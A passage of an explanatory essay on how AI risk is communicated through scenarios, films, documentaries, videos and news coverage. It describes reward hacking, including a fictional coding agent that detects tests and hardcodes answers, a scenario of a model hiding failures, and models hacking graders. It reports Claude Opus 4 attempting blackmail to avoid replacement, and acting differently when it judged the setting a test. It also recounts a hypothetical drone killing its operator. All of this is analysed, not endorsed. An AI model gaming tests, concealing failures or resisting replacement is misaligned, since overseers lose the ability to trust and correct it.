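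The forecasts have since moved the other way, mainly because AI improved at programming faster than the team expected. Reports from January that the prediction had failed are now out of date. In November 2026, Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

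Readers can also check a dated scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on the method. They judged the scenario's passage on automated programming in early 2026 very accurate. The scenario was less accurate about China, which it predicted would begin merging its AI projects under government control by mid-2026.

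According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team's biggest error was its prediction about the public. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. The survey the team uses to track AI's salience has shown no progress, though the team thinks AI is much more salient than it was a year earlier and wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. The prediction looks like a miss so far, although outsiders might score it differently because the team chooses the measures and grades its own work.

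The next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes what its writers think governments should do. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, through what Axios' *First look* (2026) reports as a "verified slowdown". Readers frightened by *AI 2027*, which contains no plan that its writers endorse, can find one in *AI 2040* that its writers consider plausible enough to aim for.

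### A memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an economic scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, who then spend less, which hurts other businesses. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that, in the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. The introduction, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction".

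US shares fell sharply the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as news reports. Krugman writes that thousands of listeners panicked, though historians dispute how widespread the panic was.

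The memo may have led people to sell shares, and experiments on AI stories rarely measure whether a story changes what people do. But the evidence that it did is thin, because share prices fall for many reasons and commentators usually settle on an explanation afterwards. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) asked whether the fall was about AI at all. A stronger test would check whether shares in companies that looked vulnerable in the memo fell further than shares in similar companies in the hours after it spread.

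Even if the memo did move prices, it may not have informed anyone. Investors who sold may have learned how AI could cause a recession, or they may only have expected others to sell. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, and Fortune (2026) reported experts' warnings that panics set off by unverified online stories could slow the economy.

The memo also shows that a reader can learn little about the range of possible futures from one scenario. *AI 2027* starts from similarly rapid progress and also has AI taking jobs, but its stock market rises 30% in 2026 and is in "a historic boom" by August 2027. A reader of both would at least learn that the same technology could plausibly push share prices up or down.

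### One idea written four ways

The differences between these devices are easier to see when they all describe the same risk, such as the risk that a system trained for high scores may learn to game the scoring. Suppose a company trains an AI to repair software and scores each attempt by running a set of tests. Real repairs pass all the tests 60% of the time, while code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers passes 95% of the time. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so once the system has stumbled on this trick, it will tend to use it more often and get excellent scores, even though nobody asked it to do so.

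As a definition:

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained to get a high score learns to raise the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

This version is the most accurate of the four. It applies to both a toy program and a superintelligence, and it makes no claim about what the system wants. But a reader could memorise it and still fail to recognise an example of the problem, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how much harm it does.

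As an analogy:

> A school pays its teachers according to their pupils' marks. One teacher notices that drilling last year's questions raises marks faster than teaching the subject does. The marks go up, the teacher gets a bonus, and the pupils learn less.

Most people understand this analogy at once, and it rightly puts some of the blame on the payment scheme. But the teacher knows what the school really wanted and decides to do something else, while an AI system can game a score without any such understanding. The analogy also makes the problem look too easy to fix, because a head teacher can sit in on a lesson and see what is going on.

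*AI 2027* compares an AI system that has already learned to look good to its trainers to a teenager who has learned to smile and nod through a parent's lectures. More lectures will not change the teenager much, and the paper argues that extra training may likewise do little to the system. The analogy is a good warning against assuming that more training will always help. But it also suggests that the system had private opinions before training began, whereas training forms whatever goals an AI has.

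As a workplace scene:

> The payroll program was paying some of the night shift twice, so on Thursday afternoon Ruth Adeyemi asked the coding agent to fix it. Twenty minutes later, all forty tests passed. She had her coat on when she noticed that the fix was only nine lines long. The first line checked whether the program was running inside the test system. If it was, the next few lines supplied the forty correct answers. If it wasn't, the old program ran and still paid some of the night shift twice.

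The reader now knows what gaming a score looks like and why a series of passed tests can mislead. The scene also resembles real events. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that OpenAI's researchers caught models hacking the grading system during training, in part by finding the phrase "let's hack" in the models' reasoning.

However, the scene leaves out the agent's training, so readers may decide that the agent is lazy or sly. They also can't tell whether this happens once in ten jobs or once in ten thousand. And because Ruth catches the problem, they may conclude that an attentive employee is enough protection. If she had gone home and missed it, the scene would worry readers more, but it wouldn't be any more accurate.

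As a dated scenario:

> In March 2028, a laboratory trains a new research model and has an older model grade its reports. Reports that mention a failed experiment get lower marks. By June, the share of reports that mention a failure has dropped from 18% to 2%, and the laboratory announces that the new model is more reliable. In September, the model writes the safety assessment for its successor and finds no serious problems. Two engineers repeat the experiments by hand and find three. The launch is in nine days, and a competitor's model came out on Monday.

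Only this version shows how a small scoring fault could grow into a large danger, and how commercial pressure could stop people from correcting it. The most useful lesson, in the June entry, is that a fall in reported failures may mean fewer failures or better concealment. In a similar passage in *AI 2027*, set in April 2027, OpenBrain's researchers see their system fabricate data less and less often but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

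The drawback is that every date and percentage is made up. Each added detail makes this exact sequence less likely, even if it makes the danger easier to believe. A writer can reduce this problem by marking which parts rest on evidence, as Kokotajlo and colleagues do when they warn that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026. Here the March entry describes a kind of mistake that trainers already make, while the September entry is a guess about how a company would behave under pressure.

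## What can a single film or video do?

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City in *The Day After*, a television drama on ABC. *AI 2027* found more readers than its writers expected, but it was never likely to reach an audience that large. Social scientists questioned people before and after the broadcast, and others later studied two films about climate change. These three films are a rough guide to what a film about AI could achieve.

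### An evening in 1983

ABC's nuclear war film *The Day After* follows a surgeon, an airman from a missile base and a farming family whose daughter is about to marry. Her fiancé burns to death on his way home, and radiation later kills her. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, a history of the film's reception, explains that ABC called the film apolitical even though it contradicted the government. A defence official had claimed that people could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and earth, "if there are enough shovels to go around". In the film, farmers scoff when the government advises them to scrape off the poisoned topsoil and replant.

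Both sides of the nuclear debate wrongly expected the film to convert people. Groups that wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and wrote discussion guides, while conservatives predicted hysteria. But helplines for distraught viewers received few calls, and *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a telephone survey of parents the next night, found that the film had not been very upsetting overall.

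Opinions about policy hardly moved either. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, describe telephone surveys of random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. The film did not transform people's views of defence or nuclear war. But it helped President Reagan, whose policies many people had expected it to discredit.

Support for a freeze had little room to grow because, according to Overpeck, polls in 1982 had already found as many as eight in ten people in favour. A film arguing for AI safety standards today would face the same limit, since 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll already supported them.

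In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) asked different questions and found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and report a substantial effect on the salience of nuclear war and on people's feelings about it. People rated their chances of surviving a war lower than before and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched the film.

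The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can think about nuclear war more often without changing their mind about the freeze. But it is hard to say how much of the change came from the film. Many of the effects that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who had not watched it. The researchers credit the public controversy, which reached far more people than the broadcast did. Other news could have had the same effect, since arms talks had stalled and the United States was about to place new missiles in West Germany.

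The viewers had also chosen to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a thesis that included another study of the film, found no effect from watching it. It did find that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to tune in. Such people may be more willing to act regardless of what they watch.

Crossen and colleagues looked for public action in messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass movement. Evidence about lasting effects is mostly anecdotal. Six months later, one high school student told the *New York Times* that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote, partly because of the film. Another said he and his friends had tired of discussing it within days.

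### The film and the president

The most ambitious claim about *The Day After* is that watching it helped turn Reagan from confrontation with the Soviet Union to diplomacy, as Craig (2023) argues in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*. The public's views on policy hardly moved, so the case that the film changed history depends largely on its effect on Reagan.

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983 and wrote in *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy, and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

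Several other things happened around the same time:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 1981 | Reagan asks his military chiefs for a full plan for responding to a nuclear attack |
| 10 October 1983 | He watches *The Day After* |
| Early November 1983 | A NATO exercise, Able Archer, alarms the Soviet military |
| 18 November 1983 | The chiefs brief him on the plan, and he discusses new channels to Moscow |
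| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| January 1984 | He publicly adopts a more conciliatory policy |

The film came before the change in policy, as Craig's argument requires, but so did the other events. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) stresses intelligence reports that Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. In his diary for 18 November, Reagan called the Soviets "paranoid about being attacked" and wanted to tell them that nobody intended to attack them. He mentioned the film in the same entry, but as "anti-nuke" propaganda that the administration would "take over" to defend its existing policy. His secretary of state then appeared on ABC straight after the broadcast.

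In *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, Hänni (2016) judges that this campaign succeeded in moving the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to ways of preventing it, which suited supporters of a strong military. This shift may also explain why the film helped Reagan in the polls.

Enck (2021) reviewed intelligence documents and Reagan's diaries and found that Reagan had wanted peace with the Soviets as early as 1981, though Enck could not date his change of attitude exactly. Reagan also went ahead with the missiles in Europe after the broadcast. The film probably strengthened a fear he already had rather than reversing his policy.

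A film can terrify an official without determining how the official responds. Overpeck recounts that Reagan, in his memoirs, linked his alarm about nuclear war to faster research on a missile defence system, which was not what the freeze campaigners had hoped for. A president terrified by a film about superintelligence might negotiate a treaty, or might decide that the country had to build superintelligence first.

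### Two films about the climate

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic Ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans a week before the film's release, then three weeks and four months after it. He reports in an article of the same name that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. The gap is a little under 0.4 SD, close to the pooled estimates for narrative films compared with no message.

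Viewers were also more likely to say they would change their behaviour. These differences remained after Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political factors. However, people who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see the film, and such adjustments can fail to account for that. A Big Think columnist cites studies of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *The Passion of the Christ* which found that the films mostly drew like-minded audiences and reinforced their beliefs.

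Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale". About 29 million people, or 10% of the US population, saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. If the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it made about 3 million more people concerned. That is a lot of people for one film, but it would raise the concerned share of the population by only about 1 percentage point, which an ordinary opinion poll could not detect.

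*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed about 300 filmgoers in Norwich, England, before they entered the cinema and again as they came out, which avoided the problem of comparing viewers with non-viewers. After the film, they were more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act, but they also thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely.

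The drop in belief is fairly credible, because viewers trying to please the researchers would probably have reported more belief in extreme events as well as more worry. Lowe and colleagues found that viewers had trouble separating the science from the drama, and the wall of water in Manhattan may have made the real prospect of extreme events look like fiction too. Many viewers wanted to do something about climate change, but the film gave them little practical advice, and the public did not know what would help.

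In *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), the former US vice-president Al Gore lectures on global warming. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied ordinary filmgoers and a group of students. Across the two studies, watching the film increased all three. A month later, though, the students' willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

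One study did find that purchases of voluntary carbon offsets (payments to cancel out one's own emissions) rose by 50% in areas where cinemas showed the film, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*. Few people buy offsets, so a 50% rise could mean three buyers in every thousand households instead of two. According to a longer extract on the website Skeptical Science, little difference remained a year later.

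Two years after the premiere, another column on Big Think noted that national polls on climate change had barely changed, although Americans who were already concerned felt more strongly. A film that doesn't win over the public can still help a campaign by making existing supporters more committed, since they are the people who write letters and give money.

### What a camera can show

Nuclear war was arguably an easier subject for a film than AI is. When ABC aired *The Day After* in 1983, viewers had already seen photographs of Hiroshima and of cities flattened by conventional bombs in the Second World War. They knew that nuclear weapons existed and killed people, and Kansas, where much of the film is set, really did have missile silos. Humans have never permanently lost control of AI, so there are no photographs of that happening, and the closest image many people have is from *The Terminator*.

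This argument has limits, because the photographs showed what a bomb does to a city, while the dispute was over how likely a war was and whether a freeze would prevent one. Detailed pictures can also make people more skeptical. *The Day After Tomorrow* showed audiences in detail something nobody had seen, and the Norwich viewers believed in it less after seeing the film.

*Slaughterbots* (2017) avoids the difficulty by showing an AI danger that looks like a familiar weapon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, made the short film to win support for an international ban on autonomous weapons, and showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. In the film, an executive presents a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use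 swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that they still have time to prevent this.

Within a few minutes, the film shows how the harm would happen, who would suffer it and what specific measure could prevent it. Most warnings about AI lack these details. But the audience can't judge from the film how easily someone could build such a swarm or how well defences would work. It is also unclear whether the film gained supporters for the ban. Carpenter's survey experiment found no overall effect from reminding people of science fiction, but this doesn't settle the question, because such a reminder is much weaker than a film about the weapons themselves.

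### Three documentaries from 2026

Three feature-length documentaries about AI appeared at festivals in 2026:

| | *The AI Doc* | *Ghost in the Machine* | *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director | Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell | Valerie Veatch | Nick Holt |
| Interviews | Pessimists, optimists, critics and heads of AI companies | About three dozen experts from many fields | AI pioneers, company engineers and a bereaved mother |
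| Story | A father-to-be looks for a reason to hope | The ideas behind AI have a long and ugly history | Inventors succeed and then fear what they have made |
| Release | Sundance in January, cinemas in March, then streaming | Sundance in January | Tribeca in June, British television in November |

Roher was terrified of AI and made *The AI Doc* (2026) to work through his anxiety, according to the Utah radio programme RadioWest. His wife was pregnant with their first child. In the film, he talks first to people who expect disaster, then to optimists after his wife asks him to find some hope, and eventually to the chief executives of AI companies. RadioWest reports that what he learned made him feel both better and worse. He still sounded worried in October, when he told Democracy Now!, "I'm really scared".

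Veatch's film also began with an image generator. OpenAI invited her and other artists to test its video system Sora. She was horrified by its racist and sexist output and by the company's lack of interest in the problem. She followed footnotes to trace today's AI back through the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College to the origins of statistics and their links with eugenics. Her film also covers environmental damage and the treatment of workers.

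This account of *Ghost in the Machine* comes from Muldowney and Bender (2026), who praise the film as well researched in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* and call *The AI Doc* "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, gave interviews for both films.

Their most specific complaint is that Roher doesn't challenge false or inflated claims. One speaker says AI can make pictures "from scratch", although image generators depend on vast collections of pictures made by people. Another suggests AI could find the patterns of the whole universe much as a language model finds the patterns of language. A viewer who accepted the first claim would understand the technology less well than before, even if the film affected them strongly.

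They also noticed that some of the people who supposedly help Roher find a middle way appear earlier in the film, in clips from the same interviews. His journey from fear to balance is partly a product of the editing. A documentary needs conflict and some resolution as much as a drama does, and its director may have to arrange the material to get them.

Muldowney and Bender are less convincing when they treat as imaginary the more powerful AI that Roher's speakers discuss. Democracy Now! reported in October that AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release had further alarmed researchers. Muldowney and Bender's only evidence that *Ghost in the Machine* leaves its viewers better informed is their own reading of it. One critic thought the film was already outdated. They reply, reasonably, that history stays relevant when companies release a new product, but viewers can't learn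 from a history what the new product can do.

Tom's Guide's *I cover AI for a living* gave *The AI Doc* a much more favourable review. Its reviewer came away frightened, recommended the film to parents, and thought it avoided extreme predictions. Muldowney and Bender saw almost the opposite. In 1983, American television followed two families who disagreed in much the same way about *The Day After*. The family that favoured disarmament thought the film would wake people up, the family that favoured deterrence called it propaganda, and neither changed its mind.

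Holt and his team decided early on to keep anything technical out of their film, an unusual choice for a film about a technology. In Creamer (2026), *BTS*, he explains that they had no scientific background, and that he thought others could explain the technology better and the field was moving too fast. They concentrated on character instead, above all on Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize and who now wants to warn people about AI. A researcher found footage from the late 1980s in which people in a television studio laugh at Hinton for believing that computers might one day think.

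The other interviewees include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc 'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About'*. Holt also filmed Megan Garcia, whose son took his own life after a long relationship with a chatbot, because he wanted an example of harm that had already happened. New York Theater's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026) reports that Holt got the film's title by asking an AI system for a catchy one.

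Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, found the film enlightening and thought the people who built AI might be scarier than AI itself. A writer for the New York site Hell Gate started out not knowing how an AI could run a radio station and ended up brooding over consciousness and power. Both seem to have learned about the people who built AI and their motives. Without the technical material, the film can hardly explain how a neural network learns or why its makers can't simply specify its goals.

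All three compete with far more alternatives than *The Day After* did in 1983, when 62% of the American households watching television at that hour chose it. Holt's film aired on Channel 4 at ten o'clock on a Thursday night, when viewers could also choose from streaming services.

### After the credits

The campaign around *The AI Doc* resembles the one that nuclear freeze groups attached to *The Day After*. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit whose co-founders appear in the film, offers a discussion guide for people who have just seen it. It directs viewers who want to understand what should change to a report, and those who want to take part to a campaign called the Human Movement. The report and the campaign are linked by seven principles, which include testing AI products before release, holding companies liable for harm, and agreeing on international limits. The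 listed allies range from the Center for AI Safety to a group of engaged Buddhists.

This is a sensible response to what Lowe and colleagues found, because it gives viewers something to do while they still want to act. It also moves the film closer to advocacy. Tristan Harris, one of those co-founders, told Democracy Now! that AI has the logic of an arms race, and that this logic changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs the fear of losing to a rival. Teachers using the guide should know that the organisation behind it already has a policy programme.

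Timing may matter as much as content. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart studied visits to six websites about global warming around the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Interest was high from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their pages on release day and missed the first week or more of the extra interest. A guide to a film about AI should therefore be online before tickets go on sale. Streaming may spread interest over a longer period, since people can discover the film months later.

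### Videos online

A YouTube video can reach a large audience without a cinema or broadcaster. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has made long videos of *AI 2027* and the Sable story, and the *AI 2027* video has drawn millions of views. Some of those viewers would never have opened the original text, which takes hours to read with its supplements.

View counts are a poor measure of what people learn from a video, because they include viewers who leave early. As an invented example, suppose a 40-minute video costs $100,000 to make and gets 2 million views that last 8 minutes on average. It gets 16 million minutes of attention for well under a cent a minute. But if the explanation of why an AI system might resist correction comes at minute 25, when only 10% of viewers are still watching, it reaches 200,000 people at 50 cents each. If a quarter of them can explain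 the idea afterwards and couldn't before, the cost is $2 per person who learned it. Moving the explanation to minute 5 might teach more people than doubling the audience would.

No published study seems to have measured the last step in that calculation, which is what viewers learned from *Slaughterbots*, the three documentaries or the *AI 2027* videos. Such a study would not be hard to do. The Norwich team surveyed its filmgoers in five visits to one cinema over eight days. Researchers could ask people on their way in and out of a film about AI how a system comes to have a goal its makers did not intend, and ask them again a month later, as Nolan did with the students.

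## How does journalism turn AI harms into stories?

Megan Garcia, the bereaved mother in Nick Holt's documentary, was well known before he filmed her, because newspapers had told her son's story in 2024. News reports reach many people who would never choose to watch a film about AI.

### Two teenagers

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 and lived in Florida. He died by suicide in February 2024 after growing attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Most people first heard of him that October, through a *New York Times* report by Kevin Roose. ISPR's *Can AI, and our robot stories, be blamed for a teen’s suicide?* (2024) reprints part of the report, which opens on the last day of Sewell's life under a headline about whether AI can be blamed.

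Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, later confided in it, and died by suicide the following April. Tuquero (2025) tells his story for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The headline of O'Brien and Ortutay's (2025) Associated Press report, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, includes a victim, an act and a responsible party. Later reports follow the same pattern. For example, the CBS News headline *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* goes on to say that her mother is suing OpenAI.

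OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. According to Tuquero, the company says that he had risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer says ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". Both could be true, since OpenAI has said that some of its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, and the family says Adam was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. These details help readers understand how the harm could arise, while readers who see only the word "coached" may picture a machine that meant to hurt him.

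Detailed coverage of a suicide can lead to further deaths. The World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out the method, avoid blaming a single cause, and tell readers where to find help (in the United States, people can call or text 988). The advice about causes is hard to reconcile with a headline that names one responsible party.

### What followed

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | The *New York Times* reports Sewell's death, Character.AI promises new protections for minors, and Garcia sues |
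| August 2025 | Adam's parents sue OpenAI, and the press reports it the same day |
| September 2025 | Adam's father testifies to a Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| November 2025 | Seven more parties sue OpenAI, and Character.AI stops minors from chatting directly with its characters |
| January 2026 | Garcia settles with Character.AI and Google |
| April 2026 | Adam's mother is campaigning for a chatbot safety law in California |
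| October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI |
| December 2026 | OpenAI faces 33 coordinated lawsuits |

The Irish Times' *A teenage suicide in the US might prove a tipping point* (2025) compared Adam's case to *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants. The comparison should worry campaigners, because Sinclair wanted to help the workers, but readers were more upset about what was in their meat, and Congress passed food safety laws. Similarly, the company changes that followed the two deaths mostly protect teenagers who use chatbots and do little about other AI risks.

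It is hard to say how much of this the coverage caused, because a complaint gives reporters chat logs and a family willing to talk, and coverage may in turn encourage other families to sue. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, notes that the *New York Times* and NBC News were first to report the Raine lawsuit, on the day the parents filed it, so comparing dates cannot separate the effects of the lawsuit from those of the coverage.

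Sewell's case provides slightly more evidence. Slashdot's *Teen Dies After Intense Bond with Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) shows that Character.AI had promised time limits and more warnings while Garcia was still only planning to sue, although the company may have expected the lawsuit. According to Nover's *Is AI responsible for a teen’s suicide?*, the company also said it had been adding protections for six months, which would mean that some of them came before the news story as well.

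OpenAI's motives are just as unclear. It announced safety measures for children soon after the Raine lawsuit, and LAist noted that the announcement did not mention Adam. PolitiFact asked how long the company had been working on parental controls and got no answer. The controls might have been a response to the lawsuit or the publicity, or an existing project that the company sped up.

The settlement is easier to attribute. Garcia reached it with Character.AI and Google on secret terms, according to the newsletter Participatory Mind. It depended on a lawsuit, though bad publicity may have made the companies keener to settle. The state lawsuits have another likely cause. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims echo those the states had just settled with Meta, and suggest that this success encouraged the attorneys general.

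*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Some have received far more coverage than others, so comparing them could help separate publicity from other possible causes of new safety features. If those features tended to follow the famous cases and not the obscure ones, publicity would be the better explanation.

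### Searches for "AI regulation"

Coverage should affect what people search for more directly, since they can't look up a case they have never heard of. Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, when the press covered the death of an unnamed Belgian man in 2023, then Sewell's, then Adam's. The Belgian case became news through an interview with the man's widow, so coverage seems to be enough to increase searches even without a lawsuit.

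Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, then rose along with coverage of Adam's death. The open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the international summit at Bletchley Park had not produced a comparable rise. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that stories of present harm can raise public interest in regulation where warnings of catastrophe have failed.

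The timing fits, but this is one rise in one search term, and other explanations were not tested. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose that month, which is odd if people were reacting to a teenager's death. Google may have changed how it counted, or people may have been searching more about AI in general. Comparing the results with an unrelated term, such as "AI recipes", would help rule out these explanations. Google's public figures are also relative, so "close to zero" means few searches compared with the busiest point on the graph, and the data end too soon to show whether the interest lasted. Even if it did, hardly anyone named AI or technology in Gallup's poll almost a year later.

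### How common is the harm?

Like Denise Hall's story, these two cases can't show readers how often such harms happen. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. These cases are easy to remember: participants in focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly brought up Sewell and Adam unprompted. The team acknowledges that Adam's death may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, but still recommends using vivid stories of present-day harm, "regardless of how common they may be", because it wants to get people to act. A teacher or reporter who wants readers to judge accurately how common these harms are can't accept that trade-off so easily.

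Adding a number to a personal story helps only if it is the right number. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. WSB-TV's *Parents grapple with AI safety for children after teen’s death* put the figure of more than a million beside Adam's story, and a viewer could easily misread it as the number of people ChatGPT endangers each week.

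The estimate counts people who showed signs of distress to a chatbot, whatever the cause. Many would have been in distress anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. To measure the harm chatbots cause, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 teenagers who never use a chatbot have a serious crisis in a given month, and 22 in every 10,000 who use one do. If the two groups are otherwise alike, chatbots account for 2 of the 22 crises, but a reporter could find a heartbreaking story behind any of the 22.

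The number of lawsuits is no better a measure, because it depends on how many families discover the chat logs, find a lawyer and can bear to go to court. But the cases would matter even if the rate of harm were low. A product with hundreds of millions of users can harm many people even if it harms a tiny share of them, and one well-documented case may be enough to show that a safeguard doesn't work.

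### A blackmail test in the headlines

Reporters also write about things that AI systems have done only in tests or in conversation with a journalist. In February 2023, Roose published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, declared its love and urged him to leave his wife. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which criticizes such coverage, calls the article a turning point and quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer describing it as "one of the most-read stories in The New York Times history".

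Two years later, Anthropic published the results of safety tests on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It could infer from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and had deliberately left it few options besides blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of the runs in which the emails implied that the new system shared its values.

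The testers' scenario already had a secret, a threat and a deadline, like a short story, so journalists had little to add. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and TechCrunch's was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Both headlines describe what the model did but leave out that the company, the engineer and the affair were invented. Someone who saw only the headlines could reasonably think that Claude had blackmailed a real person, or that it would usually do so when someone tried to switch it off.

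The 84% is the share of runs in which the model chose blackmail once it was in that situation. The test doesn't measure how often the situation would arise. Suppose one in a million AI office assistants ever learns both that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible has a guilty secret. Even at 84%, there would be fewer than one blackmail attempt per million assistants on average. That rate is low, but companies may run many millions of assistants.

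Readers could also make the opposite mistake of dismissing the result because the testers staged the situation. Staged tests can still be informative, as car crash tests are. Anthropic's follow-up in June 2025 covered 16 models from several companies and found that most would resort to blackmail in at least some runs, so the problem was not limited to Claude. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, which a good report needed to include along with the 84% figure.

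### The drone that attacked nobody

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, described to a conference in London a drone simulation that had never been run. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could call off a strike. The drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

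The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published an account of the talk, and news outlets around the world covered it. Vice's headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The Air Force then denied that it had run such a simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added his correction to its account, and Vice changed its headline.

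The story had spread quickly because its source was a senior officer in a relevant job, it could be told in three sentences, and it resembled well-known films. It also illustrates a real problem, a system finding unintended ways to raise its score. Hamilton said the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

A thought experiment shows what could follow from certain assumptions, not what a particular system did in a simulation. Readers who believed the first version therefore thought there was evidence that didn't exist. Those who then saw the correction might have wrongly concluded that the whole idea was made up. One call to the Air Force before publication could have prevented both mistakes.

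### Does human-sounding language mislead?

Critics often criticize the vocabulary of these stories. Words such as "blackmail", "rogue" and "decided" suggest a mind with motives. The Associated Press advises its journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems. Hou and colleagues, whose "Doomsday" packet worsened readers' views of AI's effect on society, designed their main experiment to test whether such language matters.

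Researchers took excerpts from published explanations of chatbots and of recommendation systems, such as those that choose what people see on YouTube, and wrote two versions of each. In one version they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis covered 718 people across the four resulting groups. Each person read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after.

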